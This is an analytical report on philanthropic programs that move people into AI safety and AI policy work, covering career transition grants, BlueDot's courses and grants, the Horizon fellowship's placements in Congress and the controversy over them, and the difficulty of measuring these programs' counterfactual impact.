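| Career development and transition funding | 2022 to 2024 | $6,725,013 |
| Career transitions after the FTX collapse | Updated March 2024 | $753,162 |

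The first row comes from Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, and the next three come from a later Open Philanthropy record of the same program. The rows may overlap, because the total for 2022 to 2024 could include the February 2022 awards and the scholarships. Depending on the overlap, the six records add up to between $9.2 million and $15.4 million. The higher figure is about two thirds of the two-year grant MATS received in 2025.

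There is no public total for spending in 2025 or 2026, and no public figure for the number of recipients or the acceptance rate. Outsiders can't calculate the average grant or how much of the money went to AI safety rather than biosecurity.

The funder has been more open about some of its other career grants. Coefficient Giving published a review of 28 grants to organizations that help people into high-impact work on various causes. It reported that most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements, and that some proposals were judged by how many valuable career changes they would produce for their cost. A similar review of CDTF would be easy to write and would not need to name anyone.

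### Two recipients

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety and decided to change careers. Her CDTF grant let her quit, spend a summer preparing, and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. Afterwards she interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where she helped write StrongREJECT, a widely used test of whether people can trick a language model into giving harmful answers. She then joined the British government's AI Security Institute, where she looks for signs of misalignment in frontier models.

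She followed her plan, although the details changed. At university she worked on how several AI systems learn to cooperate, and at Berkeley she started on how AI could learn human values before moving to the safety of language models. The degree still turned her from a software engineer into a safety researcher, which was the purpose of the grant.

Bryce Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a company that made biologists' software easier to use. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career, partly with the help of 80,000 Hours. His grant covered three to six months of living expenses and came with an invitation to spend a week at Constellation, the research center in Berkeley. He meant to work through beginners' projects in technical AI safety, but his plan changed almost at once.

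Then SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship. His funder did not hold him to his proposal, so he could drop the projects and build a test of how well AI agents can design proteins with biologists' software. The test made better use of what he already knew and was a better result than the projects would have produced. SecureBio later hired him full time.

Cai told Coefficient Giving that the grant "took a large weight off" him, and estimated that he would otherwise have moved several months later. The size of his grant is not public, but suppose a $30,000 grant gains four months of work. The funder then pays the equivalent of $90,000 for a year. If the same grant gives someone a one-in-five chance of a five-year career in the field that she would not otherwise have had, the expected gain is a year of work, at a third of the price. Either grant could be good value,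 but people who might never enter the field without one are worth looking for.

Coefficient Giving chose these cases for the page inviting applications. The other two recipients described there also work on AI risk, so the page includes no one who spent the money and went back to their old job. All four also had contact with other organizations that Coefficient Giving funds, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the grant. Souly had taken BlueDot's course and Cai had read 80,000 Hours before applying.

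### Leaving a job for a grant that ends

A person who quits a job to take a grant may have no income when the grant ends. In an online discussion about money for young researchers, a critic of Open Philanthropy advised people not to resign on the promise of one year's funding. The critic argued that a career change usually takes longer than that, and that funding for a second year might depend on whether the person fitted the funder's political priorities. The critic suggested negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding another funder to cover a further year or two, and would largely discount staff assurances about future grants.

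A member of the capacity-building team replied that CDTF grants are one-off by default and that most recipients seem to know this. Most grants last less than a year, with those for doctorates the main exception. When a grant pays for independent research, the team sometimes warns the recipient that it probably won't renew the grant. The staff member guessed that most recipients find paid positions in less than a year.

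The reply addresses only the danger of misleading recipients about a second grant. Someone who never expected one still needs a job. Even if the guess is right and a recipient finds work within a year, she could run out of money first. Suppose she has a six-month grant and spends $4,000 a month.

| Months from start of grant to first paycheck | Months without income | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
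| 6 | 0 | $0 |
| 9 | 3 | $12,000 |
| 12 | 6 | $24,000 |
| 18 | 12 | $48,000 |

The critic agreed that short grants were often reasonable but worried about the job market. The critic thought that few organizations doing good work had money to hire, and that people without savings would tend to end up at the big companies building more powerful AI. That would be a loss for the funder and disappointing for the recipient.

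Money is less scarce now, and the critic had acknowledged that the shortage might ease within a year or two. But employers still prefer people who need little supervision. A six-month grant is probably a modest risk for an experienced security engineer but a much larger one for a recent graduate who plans to spend it studying alone.

Independent researchers face the renewal problem most directly, because another grant may be their only way to continue. *Uncommon career advice* describes someone whose funder paid for a year's work on a project and then refused to fund a second. The post compares this to an employee who works hard for nearly a year without ever meeting a manager, then loses the job without severance pay after a different manager reads a written report. The post is about funders in general, and the comparison is a little unfair to one that says from the start that it won't renew,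 although a researcher who has been warned still loses the income.

Longer grants would help, but they cost more and reduce the pressure to find out whether a plan is working. In the same online discussion, one participant wanted exploratory grants of at least two years, with few required results and occasional guidance from an experienced researcher. A former MATS fellow who had benefited from early-career support was more doubtful, because many fellows had received grants to continue their research after the program and relatively little seemed to have come of it. The former fellow still supported such grants but wanted a higher standard for them.

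A cheaper solution would be a reserve for people who are still looking for work when their grant ends. Recipients would then have less reason to take the first job they were offered. Three extra months at $4,000 a month would cost $12,000 per person. If 40% of recipients needed them, the reserve would add an average of $4,800 to each grant.

The 40% figure depends on the staff member's guess, which Coefficient Giving could easily check. Recipients already have to report paid work that begins during the grant, so it should know how many found a job before the money ran out. It could also contact every recipient six, 12 and 24 months after the grant ends to ask whether they have paid work, whether that work is in the field, how long they went without income, and whether they went into debt. The results should count people who don't reply as unknown instead of leaving them out.

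That would test the guess about jobs. To learn whether the grants caused the career changes, the funder would also need to follow applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them also found work in the field within a year, CDTF would mainly be saving people time and worry.

### When FTX collapsed

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, some individuals and organizations had made plans around grants that the FTX Future Fund had promised them and that never arrived. Others had been paid but feared a clawback, in which the people handling a bankruptcy demand the return of money the company gave away before it failed.

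Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for help if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community, but it did not promise funding. Applicants had to meet its normal standard, which it expected to raise, and it warned that a sizeable fraction might fail. It agreed to consider the value of stability in its decisions. The form was quick to complete, and one applicant reported being asked for old material sent to the Future Fund instead of a new proposal.

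A commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee to cover any clawbacks, which might spare many people worry at little cost. A staff member said the organization did not expect to offer this. Another commenter said a guarantee could backfire by encouraging creditors to pursue people they would otherwise have left alone, just as a graduate student with no money becomes worth suing once insured.

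Open Philanthropy eventually recorded $753,162 in career transition support for individuals who had lost Future Fund money. The figure excludes help for organizations, so the total response was larger. As with CDTF, there is no public count of how many people applied or succeeded.

New applicants to Open Philanthropy also had to wait, because it temporarily paused most of its longtermist grantmaking while it reconsidered its standards. It kept its existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent and clearly strong cases, and small grants were especially likely to qualify. For someone about to resign from a job, a signed grant was therefore much safer than an encouraging conversation about a future one.

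### BlueDot's transition grants

BlueDot Impact, best known for its courses, now makes similar grants. BlueDot's *The Bridge*, an early description of the program, presents the grants as support for people with strong records who are ready to leave their careers. BlueDot has since awarded 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, according to its *Career Transition Grants*. The grants average about $63,000, and their total is already about four fifths of CDTF's recorded total for 2022 to 2024.

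| | CDTF | BlueDot's transition grants |
|---|---|---|
| Size | No published range | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Graduate degrees | A large share of grants | Generally not funded |
| Part-time plans | Funded in at least one case | Not funded |
| Need for the money | No equivalent support from elsewhere | Funding must improve the plan, but the move may be possible without it |
| Countries | Any | 23 excluded, including China and India |
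| Usual time to decide | Six weeks | Two weeks |
| Required reports | Other income, changes in enrollment | Weekly updates, regular check-ins, final report |

The programs also differ on how people should learn. One of the CDTF examples is six months of self-guided study, while an earlier version of BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* told applicants to talk to people, try short projects and apply for jobs rather than spend "six months alone with a laptop." BlueDot's approach seems better for most people, since a recipient who meets researchers every week will find out sooner if she is on the wrong track. Cai's plan improved because of an employer's offer rather than anything he read.

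BlueDot's rule on degrees is harder to judge. BlueDot says that a master's or a PhD is not the most direct route for most people, and a four-year doctorate does look like a poor choice if AI may soon do much of the research. But Souly, who discovered AI safety through BlueDot's course, got into the field through a master's degree. Under BlueDot's current terms, she would have had to argue that she was an exception.

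BlueDot asks for evidence that applicants are "already moving," such as recent research, writing or organizing. This favors people who are more likely to succeed, including without the grant. BlueDot accepts this because it is willing to pay to make a career change faster or more ambitious. It first limited the grants to people in its network but now considers anyone outside the excluded countries, which should bring in more people who have no other source of help.

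The full-time rule increases the financial risk, because a recipient can't keep even a part-time job. If she finds full-time work early, she must return the remaining money. If her search takes longer than planned, BlueDot doesn't promise to extend the grant. A cautious person could start with one of BlueDot's rapid grants, which can pay for exploration or a small project before she decides whether to resign. BlueDot's *Grants* lists them at up to $20,000. BlueDot has made 1,359 of them, averaging about $3,200.

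In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it and BlueDot would jointly evaluate CDTF applications for several weeks, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions. It gave no reason. BlueDot's staff may know some applicants from its courses, and a second reader could notice strengths that the first one missed. But an applicant who is rejected by one program and then applies to the other may be judged by the same people again.

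In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot about $5 million over two years, and Coefficient Giving still supports it. Someone who follows the critic's advice to find a second funder would therefore need to look beyond BlueDot.

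## Placing technology fellows in government

A policy fellowship pays someone's salary while they work in a policy job, usually in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, whereas a career grant pays someone to prepare for a new job. Most AI safety training is for researchers, so policy fellowships are one of the few organized routes for people who would rather work on laws and regulations.

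Offices accept fellows because they have few experts of their own. As late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such specialist. Aides usually handle AI alongside several other subjects and rely on committee staff for technical knowledge.

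### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, took over the fellowship that Open Philanthropy started. Applicants for its 2027 class answer written questions, provide references, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The program includes ten weeks of part-time remote training. Rutgers University advertises it to people ranging from graduating students to senior professionals.

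Fellows choose which hosts to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, but each host decides whether to make an offer. During the full-time placement, Horizon pays the fellow's salary and benefits, and the host directs the fellow's work.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or the federal government, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy paid some fellows in the first class directly and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host required. Fellows who weren't citizens could be ineligible for posts that needed a security clearance. Legal permission to pay fellows doesn't settle which bills they should work on or how much the public should know about who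 pays them.

### The first class

Open Philanthropy launched its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, with applications due by September 15. According to the announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the program aimed to grow the community of people working on US policy related to the funder's longtermist priorities, especially AI and biosecurity.

Applicants for placements in Congress and federal agencies were expected to have several years of professional experience and expertise in a relevant technology. Think tanks also had junior places for recent graduates. No applicants needed policy experience, but all had to be eligible to work in the United States.

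Fellows headed for agencies and think tanks trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, spent a weekend in Washington, and then had two months to find a host. Those headed for Congress trained full time for three weeks and then had three more weeks to find an office. Fellows who didn't find a placement had to leave the program. Open Philanthropy expected this to be rare, because similar programs had more interested offices than fellows. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019.

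Open Philanthropy named all 15 members of the 2022 class and their hosts.

| Host | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only a third of the class worked in government, including Max Katz, an astrophysicist who left the chipmaker NVIDIA to work on technology and energy for Senator Martin Heinrich. A few fellows had worked at institutes that study extinction risks, but others had quite different interests. Krystal Jackson had been an organizer for Data for Black Lives, a civil rights group, and Michael Yang had studied fairness in algorithms.

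### The $3 million and the move to Horizon

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Good Ventures' grant record, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, gives the sum as $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the hosts and other program costs. Open Philanthropy lists the grant under AI and biosecurity, not capacity building, so the capacity-building team's totals may not include it.

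The record describes the same $2.9 million as grants to fellows and hosts, so Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is not quite accurate in calling it seed funding for Horizon. But Horizon's founders did run the program. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said they started it while working as consultants to the funder, which they did until they could set up a legal entity and pay salaries themselves.

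Horizon then received much larger sums, with tax filings showing $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%, in 2023. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $6.5 million. Both manage money for other donors and distribute it on their advice, but the filings don't name those donors. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people provided nearly half of this money, or whether any of them also give through Good Ventures.

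Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*. That total apparently includes Open Philanthropy's first class. In 2026, Horizon was training and placing another 35 fellows, its largest cohort yet.

Horizon also helps people who don't have a placement. Its Career Accelerator, a part-time remote program launched in April 2025, offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000. The second cohort had 45 participants, and Horizon had approved 15 grants when it published the job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

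### Where fellows go afterwards

Horizon has advertised placement rates of 100% and "nearly 100%," but these figures are hard to interpret. Under Open Philanthropy's original terms, people became fellows only after they found a host, so the rate would have been 100% by definition. Horizon now calls people fellows while they are still looking for a host, which makes "nearly 100%" the more meaningful figure.

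The claims about alumni's later careers have changed too. In 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that all its alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service jobs or to graduate programs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, leaves out the graduate programs and describes all alumni as staying in policy and public service roles. By 2026 Horizon itself was saying "a large majority" rather than all. Some alumni may have left the field, or Horizon may have stopped counting graduate students.

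None of these figures includes the number of alumni or separates government from think tanks and companies. Most of the first class started at a think tank, and a fellow who starts at one and stays there presumably counts as a success. The categories can also overlap. Brian O'Neil, a 2025 fellow, was due to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

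TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives a more useful figure. It reports that 30 of the program's 130 fellows became full-time congressional staff and five more were about to. Together they make up 27% of fellows, if the 130 includes those five. This measure is much narrower than the one behind Horizon's 100%, since a fellow who took a job at a federal agency wouldn't count. Horizon could publish the same figure for its own congressional fellows. At least one of them would count, because the Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full time.

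### Politico's reporting

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Congress was then deciding how to regulate AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

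Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to have a license to develop advanced AI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting with technology executives showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich.

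Critics feared that one donor's priorities would enter legislation through staff the donor paid for. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that focusing on the risk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the leading AI companies from competition.

Open Philanthropy had links to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

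Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He also said they should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies, and he called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from."

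### What the funder, Horizon and the offices replied

Levine said that the money for OpenAI was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and help smaller competitors. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He described Horizon as independent of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when asked how much of its money Open Philanthropy provided. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, because the total depended on how many extended their placements.

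The congressional offices mostly said that fellows followed instructions. Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductors and research. Young's fellow was mainly helping him with a commission on biotechnology. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

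Levine and Zwetsloot both said that their organizations did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but these denials are less convincing. In 2021, applicants had to write a statement on how their interests and plans matched Open Philanthropy's goals, according to *Technology Policy Fellowship*, an online discussion with the organizers. The organizers said that, unlike TechCongress and AAAS, they were "particularly excited" about fellows who shared the funder's focus on long-term effects. Politico found similar language in a document last updated in August 2022, although the document also described ideological diversity as valuable and did not require any particular worldview. The language later disappeared from Horizon's page about the fellowship.

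An interest in catastrophic risk therefore counted in an applicant's favor at first, though it was not required. Selection was clearly not rigid, since the program admitted Jackson, and Politico named Data for Black Lives among the groups trying to counter Open Philanthropy's influence. Horizon may well have dropped the preference when it became independent.

Levine also said that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing the first fellows. The application page, however, described all of this as the funder's own work and made any extension subject to the funder's agreement. Both accounts could be true if the consultants acted in Open Philanthropy's name, but applicants would have had little reason to suspect that they did.

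### Later reporting on export controls

The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in 2025, when the dispute was about selling advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support limits on those sales, as do many people who worry mainly about China's military. According to Horizon's own profiles, a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and another at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had researched them. Both received offers to stay in government.

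Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act that August to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Banks has strong views on China and could easily have proposed the bill without a fellow.

The Examiner also found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken Horizon fellows. Some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. These findings make it unlikely that Horizon serves one party, but they don't rule out influence on a narrower question, such as chip exports, where members of both parties agree with the donor.

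| Claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The funder paid for staff in Congress | Grant records and published placements | The full cost, and the donors behind some of the money |
| Fellows worked on AI policy | Horizon's profiles, offices' statements and photographs from the Senate meeting | The text of any bill that a fellow wrote |
| The funder steered their work | An early preference for applicants who shared its interests | Any instruction to a fellow about a bill |
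| A fellow shaped the GAIN AI Act | Banks hosted a fellow while his office drafted earlier letters about NVIDIA and China | Whether the fellow was still there when the office wrote the bill, and any account of what the fellow did |
| AI companies would benefit | Investments, a grant and personal ties | Agreement on whether licensing helps or hurts them |

The first two claims are well supported. The others are inferences, and the last is the weakest. For the ties to benefit Anthropic, a fellow would have had to promote licensing and change a senator's bill, and the bill would have had to become a law that helped the company. Yet Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023.

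The funder more plausibly influenced Congress through the selection of fellows than through orders. A busy senator with one AI specialist will hear a lot about whatever that specialist considers important, and a program that chooses people who already worry about catastrophic risk doesn't need to tell them what to say.

### Older fellowships

Levine and Zwetsloot both defended the arrangement by pointing to TechCongress and AAAS. Outside groups have long paid for congressional fellows. The American Political Science Association's *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists nine fellows in House offices alone.

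Some of these fellows also work on subjects that matter to their sponsors. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* presents its fellows' contributions to the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law passed in 2024, as an achievement. Stretton's rule would presumably have kept them from working on it, since a society of nuclear professionals has an obvious interest in nuclear policy.

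The precedent shows that Horizon did nothing unusual by paying specialists to work on their own subject. It is a weaker answer to Skaggs's complaint, because anyone who meets a fellow from the American Nuclear Society can guess the sponsor's interests from its name, but the name "Horizon Institute for Public Service" doesn't indicate Open Philanthropy's funding.

The older programs aren't entirely separate from Horizon either. According to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Both placed fellows before Horizon existed, so the grants don't undermine the precedent, but Horizon should mention the grants when it cites these programs in its defense.

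### Designing a fellowship that hosts can trust

A single donor can start a program quickly. Open Philanthropy's first fellows were at work within about a year of the application deadline. But a program that depends on one donor has a strong reason not to displease it, and so does a fellow who hopes for a second year. Having several donors is safer, provided that no single donor supplies most of the money. Horizon told the Examiner that its many donors span the ideological spectrum. It could support this claim by publishing each donor's share of its funding, including donors who give through intermediaries.

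Selection is harder, because a donor who pays for AI fellows reasonably wants people who care about AI. Choosing for skill alone might produce excellent staff who spend the year on other issues, such as broadband. In the 2021 application, candidates had to name one specific policy the government should pursue on AI, biosecurity or a related technology, and explain why. This was a good alternative to the question about the funder's goals, because reviewers could judge the reasoning whatever the conclusion, especially if some of them disagreed with the donor.

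Stretton's rule is too broad for this kind of fellowship. Open Philanthropy cared about AI policy in general, so the rule would have barred its fellows from working on the subject they were there to explain. A narrower rule would keep fellows away from provisions that could greatly affect a company in which a major donor has invested. In 2023, fellows could not have worked on the licensing plan, because of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, but they could still have explained to a senator how language models work.

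Disclosing who funds them has become riskier for the fellows. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon, which has hosted Horizon fellows, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also attacked the movement. A fellow there might reasonably prefer that nobody ask who pays her, but reporters have already traced the money twice, and the link will do her more damage if her host learns about it from a newspaper than if she mentioned it at the interview. Horizon could publish each fellow's name and office, as the political scientists do, and add the subjects she works on and the program's largest donors.

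## Measuring what the programs achieved

Horizon knows how many of its fellows stayed in policy work, but not how many would have found policy jobs without it. The other programs that Coefficient Giving supports have the same problem. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between where people ended up, which a funder can look up, and where they would have ended up without the program, which nobody can observe.

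### How a useless program can look effective

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a fellowship. One hundred are strong candidates, who have a 60% chance of entering AI safety whether or not anyone trains them. The other 900 have a 10% chance. The organizers admit 100 people, including 80 of the strong candidates. The fellowship teaches nothing and changes nobody's plans.

| | Strong candidates | Other candidates | Number who enter the field | Share |
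|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 80 | 20 | 48 + 2 = 50 | 50% |
| Rejected | 20 | 880 | 12 + 88 = 100 | 11% |

The organizers could truthfully advertise that half of their alumni work in AI safety, more than four times the rate among rejected applicants. If they got better at choosing and admitted all 100 strong candidates, the rate would rise to 60%, even though the fellowship would still be useless.

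Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, suspects that something like this affects real programs. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), she points to the 30% of MATS alumni who would have attended without a stipend and argues that people so motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. Her suspicion is reasonable, but someone who would work unpaid may still need a mentor to become good at research.

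A program can also fail to add anyone to the field if its alumni take jobs that equally good people would have filled. Thomas-Walters therefore asks whether the person would have entered the field without the program, and whether the employer would have found someone as good. Nearly all of the evidence from programs addresses the first question.

### What people in the field said had influenced them

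According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team ran two similar surveys about people's careers, in 2020 and 2023. The team wanted to evaluate its own grants and to learn whether capacity building was worth funding at all. Each survey reached a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so, including employees of AI labs, staff of technical, policy and field-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers.

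In one section, respondents wrote down the four influences that mattered most to their current career. They didn't choose from a list, and answers included "my partner." In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one program or organization that the team was funding.

| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
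| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| Writing by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy itself | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online course that became BlueDot's | 5 | 2% |

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building. If a career adviser supplies some of the names, career advice will look more influential than it is. She also notes that respondents knew Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

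The answers are also old, mostly reflecting what happened between 2020 and 2022. This explains much of the low figure for MATS, because the program had only just begun, while university groups had been introducing students to effective altruism for years.

By 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding many of the ways people learn about AI risk, including student groups, conferences, career advice, courses and fellowships. Almost anyone who entered the field through an organized program would have passed through something it funded, and might well name it. The 60% is therefore good evidence that organized programs matter to people in the field, but weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy picked the right ones.

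No correction can turn these answers into a success rate, because Open Philanthropy left out people who joined a program but never entered the field. Suppose 2,000 people work on catastrophic risks and a quarter of them, 500, credit a university group. Those 500 would be one in ten members if 5,000 students had ever joined such groups, but one in 100 if 50,000 had. The survey result would be 25% either way, but the cost per career could differ tenfold.

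### Where 647 fellows went

Alumni records start with everyone who joined a program. Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships that can lead directly to a job. Of these, 218 came from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which trains people in AI governance. The others came from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS.

Clay found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one earlier, and 72 (11.1%) did one later. He was surprised that the two figures were so close, since none of the nine programs is meant to be much more advanced than the others. MATS fellows were more likely to have come from another program (15.1%) than to go on to one (6.9%). ERA fellows were more likely to go on to another program (20.2%) than to have come from one (9.5%).

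A second fellowship could mean that the first one didn't lead to a job, or that a career change takes six months of support instead of three. The 11.1% will probably rise, because some of the 647 fellows were still in their fellowships and had not had time to start another.

People who attend more than one program make every program's results look better. If someone attends ERA, then MATS, and then gets a job, both programs can report a success, although the field has gained at most one person. The nine programs' totals in Clay's data add up to 665, which is 18 more than the number of people, presumably because some attended two of the nine. Many more had attended programs outside the nine, such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp.

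Clay also estimated that about 80% of the fellows worked in AI safety and 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That would be about 18 people in the first group for every one in the second, a better ratio than the 8 to 1 reported for MATS. The comparison is rough, because a lab employee outside the safety teams could be a lawyer or a recruiter rather than a capabilities researcher.

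Both percentages are rough. Clay produced them quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment, rather than a formal definition, to decide what counted as AI safety. He described them as only "directional". He also asked for help working out how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship. Thomas-Walters reports that he called this question "The Golden Egg" and that, as far as she can tell, nobody has answered it.

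### How many careers BlueDot changed

BlueDot Impact's courses reach far more people than any fellowship. The organization says it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and that its first AI safety course had 400 participants the following year. Students now discuss AI safety online in small cohorts for 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. When BlueDot's founders announced the organization, they said many capable people were already interested in important problems but needed support to switch careers. They thought such people were more likely to switch after studying the subject with others for a while.

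80,000 Hours reached its estimate of nearly 100 careers by assuming that about 10% of the nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni in the field would not be there without BlueDot's courses. That effect is small relative to the 7,000 or more people BlueDot has reached. On that assumption, about 900 of them (12.9%) would have entered the field without the courses, and about 1,000 (14.3%) did with them.

An effect of 1.4 percentage points would be very hard to detect. If BlueDot admitted applicants at random, it would need about 9,000 people in the course and 9,000 outside it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and it has trained only about 10,000 people so far. The 10% is therefore likely to remain an assumption, even though the cost per career depends heavily on it.

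In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $25,649,888 over three years for BlueDot, according to Good Ventures. Dividing that sum by the number of careers would be misleading, because it mostly pays for future students. Earlier students cost much less. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* records a grant of £300,000, about $389,000, and BlueDot says it raised $5 million in 2024. A record of Open Philanthropy's August 2024 grant gives $2,468,511 but shows that the amount changed in February 2025. The table uses a rough figure of $5.4 million for this earlier funding.

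| Assumed effect | Careers gained from 1,000 alumni | Cost per career, earlier money | Cost per career, 2025 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $270,000 | $1,282,000 |
| 5% | 50 | $108,000 | $513,000 |
| 10% | 100 | $54,000 | $256,000 |
| 20% | 200 | $27,000 | $128,000 |
| 30% | 300 | $18,000 | $85,000 |

The true cost of the careers counted so far is probably between the figures in the last two columns, and closer to the lower figure. BlueDot had trained at most about 4,800 people by the end of 2024, so some of the 7,000 must have taken courses after the large grant. The 2025 grant would have to produce about 475 additional careers in three years to match the 10% row at the earlier cost.

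An analysis of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course gives some evidence about which row is likely to be right. The organizers accepted 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. They judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when the course began, and found that 123 were working on it by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot thought most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

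If the course changed the plans of all 20, it was responsible for 16% of its alumni in the field, at about £7,500 each. That makes 10% look reasonable. But ChatGPT appeared during the same two years and drew many people's attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. The 16% could also be too low, because some of the 85 who already wanted to enter the field might have given up without the course.

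The analysis also suggests that the figure of 1,000 includes people who were already in the field when they started the course. About 5% of the 2022 students were. If the same was true of all 7,000 people, that would be around 350 of the 1,000, and the 10% should apply only to the other 650.

BlueDot Impact's advertising is less useful than this older analysis. BlueDot tells applicants that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define those roles or give the number of graduates. The figure is well above the 14% that 80,000 Hours' numbers imply for AI safety jobs. Perhaps BlueDot counts other kinds of work, or leaves out people who didn't finish.

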